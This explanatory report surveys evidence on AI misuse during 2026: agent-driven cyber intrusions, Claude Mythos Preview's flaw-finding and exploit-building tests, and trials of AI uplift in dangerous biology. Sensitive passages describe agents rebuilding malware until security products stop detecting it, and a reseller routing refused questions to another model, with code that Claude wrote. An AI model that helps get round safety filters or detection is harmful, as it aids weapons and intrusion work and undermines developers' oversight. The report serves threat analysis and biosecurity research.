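Google's threat-intelligence group regularly reports on AI misuse, in steadily stronger language. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in scouting, deception and malware development. In May, Google wrote of "industrial-scale" use. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google reported that a criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours.

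Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, described a "new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" by people using ARTEX and similar frameworks. On 16 November Google reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous groups of agents, and said this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

Google's shorter post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes a Google defence product that uses the company's own AI, which is a reason to be careful with the word "era". But its main finding, that attackers now use agent frameworks in real intrusions, agrees with those of the NCSC and the FBI, neither of which sells such a product.

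The NCSC's account is compatible with Google's, though it may sound less dramatic. Google mostly describes how attackers organise their work, while the NCSC's remark about novelty concerns the weaknesses they exploit. Attackers who automate nearly the whole kill chain can still get in through a password that someone forgot to remove.

For the same reason, it may be best to intervene at the target rather than the model. Anthropic's bans ended GTG-1002's use of Claude, but others adopted the method with public frameworks, stolen keys and open models. Organisations that fix known flaws and remove exposed passwords are harder to attack whichever model the intruder uses. The NCSC says such standard practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

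### Custom malware and unknown flaws

GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report, had a custom toolkit, so public tools alone don't explain its capabilities. The toolkit included two families of Windows malware, software for hacking phones, a password stealer, a platform for deceptive emails and a console for managing hijacked accounts. The group's targets included Ukrainian government bodies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

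Part of how the group used AI does look new. Agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on each detection creating more work for attackers. Anthropic argues that AI can now shift that work back to the defenders, although it says only that attackers can outpace them "at least in theory".

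Custom tools still matter, because spies who want to stay hidden in government networks have good reasons to build their own. But states had custom malware long before they had language models, and people used to rebuild it. GTG-20006 got into email accounts mainly through a form of phishing that abused genuine sign-in pages. Even in this case, AI seems to have saved a great deal of skilled work on methods that mostly already existed.

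Some attackers did find new flaws. GTG-50029, the lone activist, used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and broke into at least four websites with it. GTG-10007 found several new flaws in a major security product. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that in May, Google identified the first criminal exploit of an unknown flaw that it believed someone had developed with AI.

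Anthropic nevertheless says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. Both statements can be true, because an attacker can find a previously unknown vulnerability and exploit it with a known technique. The NCSC's statement about old weaknesses is a separate claim about the attacks the agency has seen since September, many of them by people using ready-made frameworks, whereas Anthropic picked the most notable operations it had found over several months. The NCSC's statement therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every intrusion that uses AI.

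### Speed, scale, labour or technique

The biggest change was that attacks needed less human labour. GTG-1002 needed a few people where Klein would have expected about ten, and a single activist pursued 42 targets. This largely explains the greater speed and scale, because an operator who no longer does each task by hand can run many copies of a model at once, day and night. Anthropic concludes that "the economics of the attacks have changed" while the attacks remain familiar.

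Cheaper labour can increase harm even if no attack becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose a crew breaks into one in six of its targets and can attempt 30 a month, which gives it five victims. If AI lets the crew attempt 300 a month at the same success rate, it will have 50. A test that measured only the chance of breaking into one target would show no uplift, although the number of victims had risen tenfold. Lower costs also make it worthwhile to attack small organisations that criminals would once have ignored.

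The language model is central to these intrusions because it operates the other components, whereas in the robocall and the Arup theft, the famous AI component was one replaceable step. Public discussion had partly misjudged how the model helped attackers, who gained more from its ability to run ordinary tools persistently than from any ability to invent advanced ones.

The NCSC forecast much of this. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It also expected most groups, apart from the most capable states, to rely on commercial and open-source models, and they have. It thought only those states would soon use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, but that now seems less certain because one activist can run a campaign against dozens of organisations.

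The balance between labour and technique could also change quickly. On 1 December 2026 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Attackers with such models would depend less on finding an organisation that had neglected basic security.

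## AI that finds software flaws: a case where the famous capability matters

Basic security consists largely of fixing flaws that somebody has already reported, so it gives less protection against a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-days, but did not release it to the public because attackers might misuse it. Of all the famous AI capabilities, finding software flaws probably most deserves the attention it gets.

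### Why zero-days had a special status

An attacker who relies on a known flaw has to find an organisation that has not installed the fix. A zero-day has no fix, so even a careful organisation can be exposed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme to give defenders early use of the model, adds that few people used to have the expertise to find and exploit such flaws. Someone who had it was therefore likely to be dangerous in other ways too.

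Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that an attacker who finds a flaw still has to build an exploit for it. Many real flaws are too awkward to exploit, so a count of flaws is a poor measure of danger.

Zero-days are also useful to evaluators because a model can't have learned about them in training, whereas a model that "finds" a published flaw may only be remembering it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave this as a reason for testing Mythos Preview on real software after it had scored close to the maximum on their older tests.

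### How Anthropic tested the model

Carlini and colleagues put programs and their source code on computers cut off from the internet and asked Mythos Preview to look for a vulnerability. It found almost all of the reported flaws without further human help. Another copy of the model filtered out trivial reports, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before anyone contacted the developers.

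Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. (Mozilla had already fixed these flaws.) In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale of one to five, where five meant complete control of the program. The highest level Opus 4.6 reached was three, which it did once. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully updated targets.

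One of the model's discoveries was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs and produced several dozen other findings. It cost less than $20,000 in total, which many criminal groups could afford. Anthropic engineers without security training also asked the model to find a serious type of flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning, though Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such requests failed.

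Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers may produce similar models without intending to.

Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to develop flaws into partial attacks and join those into complete ones, rather than its ability to find flaws, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. An evaluation that only counted flaws would have missed this ability. Even in this case, much of the danger came from combining steps, although one model could do the combining.

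Outside testers broadly agreed that the model was a big advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a "step up" from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute found the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

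### Who got access, and what they found

The first users included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare industries. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who could show they qualified.

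Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The partners' totals are hard to check because most of the details remain private.

More information is public about the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic's dashboard of findings from these scans now covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

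| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The number of candidates is the least informative figure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings for review, so that rate may not apply to the rest. The 94% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

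The severity of the flaws is more contentious. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human specialists agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that severe.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers usually know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, so their ratings probably deserve more weight. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes at the time, while its own detailed ledger showed 202.

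Bruce Schneier, whose attack trees helped establish threat modelling, was also suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but this means that outsiders can check only a small part of the record. That part still includes hundreds of fixed flaws, enough to show that the capability is real, even if Claude overrates many of its findings.

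### Have attackers used flaws that AI found?

Criminals have used AI to find software flaws, but only a handful of cases are public. Google reported the first in May 2026. A group of criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, which let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and build the exploit, based on the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't think they had used its own Gemini model.

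The criminals planned to attack many targets, but it is unclear whether they succeeded against any. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered, and that the software's developer has issued a fix. The stronger claim that the attack was "detected and stopped" comes from *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

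This zero-day exploit also worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so it was one part of a pipeline that still depended on stolen logins.

The second case went further. In November, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that suspected China-linked attackers had used AI agents to exploit an unknown flaw and take full control of a university server. No fixed version of the software was available. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes what appears to be the same intrusion, in which the agents succeeded after a day of failed attempts. The agents ran on a public agent framework, so the attackers needed no special software to direct them.

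The third case is the activist in Anthropic's September report, who broke into websites with an exploit that Claude helped write. That makes three public cases in which attackers had an AI-assisted exploit for a new flaw, and they are known to have got in in two of them. The count leaves out the Chinese-speaking group in the same report, which also found new flaws, because finding a flaw is not the same as using it. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) does not clearly add another case, because attackers can also "weaponize" a flaw that is already public.

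Three is almost certainly an undercount. An exploit rarely shows how its author found the flaw, and the criminals in Google's case left stylistic clues that a more careful group could have removed. But the UK's NCSC said in November that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing used no new weaknesses, so zero-days are probably still a small part of the problem.

Attackers can also exploit flaws that defenders find with AI and then publish. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026. Only one of the 14 came from Anthropic's programme. Garrity concluded that the impact so far had been "real but modest".

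That is reasonable for published flaws, but the data reveal little about flaws that attackers find and keep secret, since no public record credits those to AI. A more useful measure is Garrity's figure for the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication, which should rise if attackers are finding many more zero-days. It fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. So there was no obvious surge by June, though exploitation often comes to light months later. By 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

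### What happens after discovery

For defenders, finding a flaw is the first step. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately to the maintainers, who have to write and release a fix. Then everyone who uses the software has to install it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner.

Anthropic wrote in May that the limit on progress in software security used to be finding flaws and is now checking, reporting and fixing them. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

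The backlog has grown since then. Between the dashboard's late-August and early-November updates, the number of candidates rose by about 11,800 and the number of fixes by 208. Most candidates are unchecked, so many may not be real flaws. Finding candidates twice as fast would do little for security until somebody had time to deal with them. Delay also wastes work. Garrity found that maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

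Companies that own their code can fix vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly without the back-and-forth that open-source fixes require. The obstacle in open source therefore seems to be people's time and coordination more than the difficulty of writing the fix.

A released fix protects only those who install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws that were known but not yet widely fixed. A defender's discovery can therefore temporarily raise the risk for organisations that are slow to install fixes, even if no attacker ever finds a zero-day.

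Something similar happened in October with PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how researchers rushed to fix a major flaw that AI had found, while details leaked online and attempted attacks surged. Defenders are getting less time to make such fixes. According to Garrity, the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, and a US government directive now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days.

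Hurrying has its own risks, because a poorly tested fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Anthropic still advises organisations to test and install fixes faster. It also recommends measures that help even when a fix is late, such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logs.

### Why the strongest models rarely appear in misuse reports

Anthropic's September report found no cyberattacks that used its strongest models. One explanation is that attackers don't need them. Stolen passwords and old flaws still work, and weaker models can run the tools that exploit them.

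Weaker models can also find some new flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a website plugin within six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW used a public model to build a working attack on the Chrome browser in six days. Google has fixed the three flaws involved. XBOW's staff are specialists, so their result shows that a skilled group can build such an attack without Mythos, but not that an ordinary criminal could.

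The other explanation for the low number of incidents is that restricted access and safeguards worked, as defences may also have done in the 2024 elections. Criminals could not simply sign up for Mythos Preview, so its absence from their attacks is weak evidence that they didn't want to use it. Anthropic wrote in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely.

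Both explanations predict the same thing so far, which is why the misuse reports can't settle the matter. Other evidence could:

- **Blocked attempts.** If developers published how often known attackers tried to use the strongest models and failed, a high number would favour the second explanation. So would criminals paying much more for stolen access to those models than for access to ordinary ones.
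- **Controlled comparisons.** Testers could give similar teams either a public model or a restricted one and set them against the same simulated networks, some neglected and some well defended. If the restricted model helped only against the well-defended networks, most criminals would have little use for it, but spies might want it badly.
- **The arrival of unrestricted equivalents.** If attacks with new flaws rise sharply once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, restriction was probably holding them back. If attackers get such models and go on using old passwords, it probably wasn't.

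The third test may come soon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. By that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

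Even that test will be imperfect, because defenders have been using the head start. If the expected wave of attacks does not come, attackers may never have needed zero-days, or Mozilla and others may already have fixed the ones a new model would have found. Comparing software that Glasswing partners scanned with similar unscanned software would help show which explanation is right. For now, the first fits most of the recorded attacks, which hit organisations with basic weaknesses. The second is more plausible for well-defended targets, where an attacker may have no easier way in.

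## Trials of whether language models help people do dangerous biology

Investigators can now study dozens of computer intrusions in which attackers used AI, but no one appears to have publicly attributed a biological attack to help from AI. The AI Incident Database's *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) covers one alleged case of chatbot help with a violent attack, which involved explosives. The evidence on biology therefore comes mainly from experiments and forecasts.

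The lack of attacks is only weakly reassuring, because biological attacks were very rare before language models existed. Even if AI had doubled the yearly chance of one, the increase could take decades to show up in the records.

Assessments of biological misuse focus on language models that give an untrained person an expert's knowledge. That knowledge could be decisive if would-be attackers mostly fail because they don't know what to do, but it may change little if they fail because they lack materials or practical skill.

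The first well-known trials tested only written planning. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, found no statistically significant difference in how workable attack plans were between teams with a language model and the internet and teams with the internet alone. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, gains small enough to be due to chance. Both studies are now mostly of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

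### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay published by METR. The essay's writer helped run a trial of what such scores meant in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of that trial, the largest public one of its kind.

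The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

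Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that represent skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure in advance. These precautions made it hard for anyone to influence the outcome, though an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, was among the funders.

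The main measure was success at all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time.

Active Site gives the rates for the separate tasks in its own summary of the trial.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
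|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap, in growing cells, narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap widened to 80% against 63% and became significant, but this was one of many comparisons, and some of those will look significant by chance. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

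These figures show why it is risky to judge a pipeline from its parts. Multiplying the three core rates gives 2.0% for the model group and 1.2% for the internet group, which would put the model group ahead. The observed rates of completing all three tasks were several times higher and in the opposite order. The same able or persistent people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at growing cells. The reversed order is weaker evidence because it depends on one person's result.

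In the internet group, five people with almost no experience completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. But Active Site had given them a laboratory and the necessary materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both, including made-to-order DNA, which suppliers may screen. The virus was also simpler to make than the ones that worry governments, and participants did the tasks separately, so nobody carried a single project from start to finish.

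### What the trial could not detect

Because so few people finished, the trial had low *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

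The team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but access might have reduced success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. It still makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

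Other results suggested a modest benefit. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. Some of those people might have finished the tasks in a longer trial.

Several findings suggest that novices got less from the models than they could have. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to check whether an experiment looks right. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, the group with models lost some confidence in them, while the group without models became more confident that models would have helped.

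The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for the DNA task. Part of that task was choosing the right materials, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

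The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used a wrong one. In the reanalysis, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, so bad choices at the computer may account for about as much of the failure as poor lab work. The true success rate could be lower, since people who chose badly might also have failed in the lab. The models had often given wrong advice, and novices had no way to recognise it.

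Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. This is still a prediction, because the team tested the new models' advice but did not run a new laboratory trial with novices.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median predictions of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual success rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively.

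The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on specialists' intuition about what beginners can do, since experts may forget how hard the basics once were.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the results. When the institute asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought that novice skill mattered, but that a fivefold rise in novices' success rate would only about double the risk. That would make sense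 if causing an outbreak also involves other difficult steps. These estimates are still guesses about an event with almost no precedent, and the same people had just overestimated the effect of AI in the laboratory.

### Two trials that found large gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems that could take up to 13 hours. It reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

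That number is an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a big effect, though the novices with models got most answers wrong.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using models did better than the experts. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no language models. On many tests, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them.

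On one long virology problem, models made no clear difference: the average score was 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the part of the job where a model would have helped most. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding and digesting published research. (They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, which makes its result less reliable.)

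In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic describes a trial it ran with more expert users and a newer model. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, 16 hours each to write a complete plan for a difficult piece of virology. Twelve used the model with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. The plans written with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the others, a statistically significant difference.

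Yet nobody wrote a complete plan. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any of which would have guaranteed failure. Plans made with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, and plans made with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, contained 6.6. The best plan written with either model still had two. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. It adds that even experts would find a perfect plan hard to carry out.

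### How the results fit together

| | Laboratory work | Computer-based tasks | Written plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic |
| People | 153 novices | 57 novices | 18 biologists with doctorates |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mostly mid-2025 or slightly older | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Measure | Finished all three core tasks | Right answers | Average share of marks |
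| With models | 5.2% | Just over 17% | 0.64 |
| Without models | 6.6% | About 5% | 0.37 |

The results of the first two trials probably differ so much because of the kind of work they tested. Newer technology cannot explain the difference, because both trials used similar models and similar people. A language model can supply much of the answer to a written question, and the user only has to pass it on. In the laboratory, the user has to act on the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Zhang and colleagues also measured success one answer at a time, whereas Hong and colleagues' main measure required three successes from the same person.

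Anthropic's trial differed from the laboratory trial in many ways. Its model was almost a year newer, and its users could judge the model's suggestions and only had to produce a document. Its result therefore neither supports nor rules out the possibility that Hong and colleagues would have found a large effect with better models. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because the comparison group had only six people.

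All three results are consistent with language models being much better at providing the knowledge for a biological project than at getting a beginner through the physical work. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that models may be materially lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their trial supports the claim about expertise, but it included no laboratory work, and they say that what happens in a laboratory is still an urgent open question.

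Other biologists think people take too much comfort from the laboratory barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' data partly support this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But most of the same people failed at the next two tasks in the eight weeks they had.

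### Trials take longer than new models

Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and the models used in it were out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

In the essay published by METR, the author proposes running large trials about every six months, as a check on the quicker tests that companies can use for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Finding people who could run it was harder than funding it, and running it took four people more than a year. The author also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

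The proposal's author accepts some delay because a company can tighten its model's safeguards if a later trial gives bad results, but acknowledges that this doesn't work for an irreversible release. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

No public trial has yet measured how novices perform in a laboratory with help from a 2026 model, and in the meantime Anthropic has become more cautious. It wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it could no longer say this of its current ones. The trade publication R&D World reports that Anthropic now treats Claude Fable 5.1 as potentially lowering the barriers for someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page likewise describes such models' biological abilities as advanced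 enough for people to misuse in making weapons. These are precautionary judgements about what the models might do.

### Novices or experts?

The laboratory trial covered only one threat model, an untrained person working alone. This is arguably the wrong person to study, because experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model first. By the time a trial shows that beginners can do dangerous work, people with some training may have been able to do it for a year or more.

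Two historical cases also support this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the deadly anthrax letters in the United States in 2001.

The main reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing if they could. A country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. If each expert had a one in 100 chance of success and each novice one in 100,000, the novices would be the larger danger (0.003 expected successes against 0.002). If each novice's chance were one in a million, the experts would be the larger danger. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that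 novices could matter a great deal even if nearly all of them fail. A small trial could not measure a chance that low.

It is also unclear whether experts gain the most. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists work with Mythos Preview on threat scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, for saving them meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several thought it helped most in areas the user knew little about. One of them warned this might be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting mistakes outside their own field.

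According to Anthropic, experts could already produce largely workable scenarios without the model. The model mostly helps them work faster, since knowledge is not what limits them. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much a model might speed up people who already have the expertise to develop a weapon.

The most informative people to test may be those in between, who have some laboratory training but are stuck on a particular problem. They can follow good advice and reject some of the bad, and they still have a lot to learn. Public trials have not tested them in a laboratory. According to the METR essay, such studies are harder to run because skilled people are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work would need closer supervision. The author thinks researchers should start piloting them now.

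### Working scientists on Anthropic's service

The biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve experts rather than beginners. The report describes five uses of Claude that could support weapons development, all by scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that resold access to American models to dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days and later arranged for another developer's model to answer the questions Claude would refuse. The operator presented this change as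 a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus with pandemic potential. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher on its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that those models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

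The third involved a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application for research on another family of viruses. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The last two cases involved toxin projects with largely medical stated goals. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons. One of the two researchers told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

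Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, and it withholds their names and institutions. The same research could lead to a vaccine or a painkiller. The company describes its findings as evidence of serious dual-use research (work with both beneficial and harmful applications) by people linked to states it is concerned about, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

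The argument for concern is that a weapons programme can look like ordinary science, even to the people inside it. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work. That point is fair, but it also means that a project's innocent appearance can never clear it of suspicion. A scientist might hide behind a reseller simply because Anthropic doesn't serve their country. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

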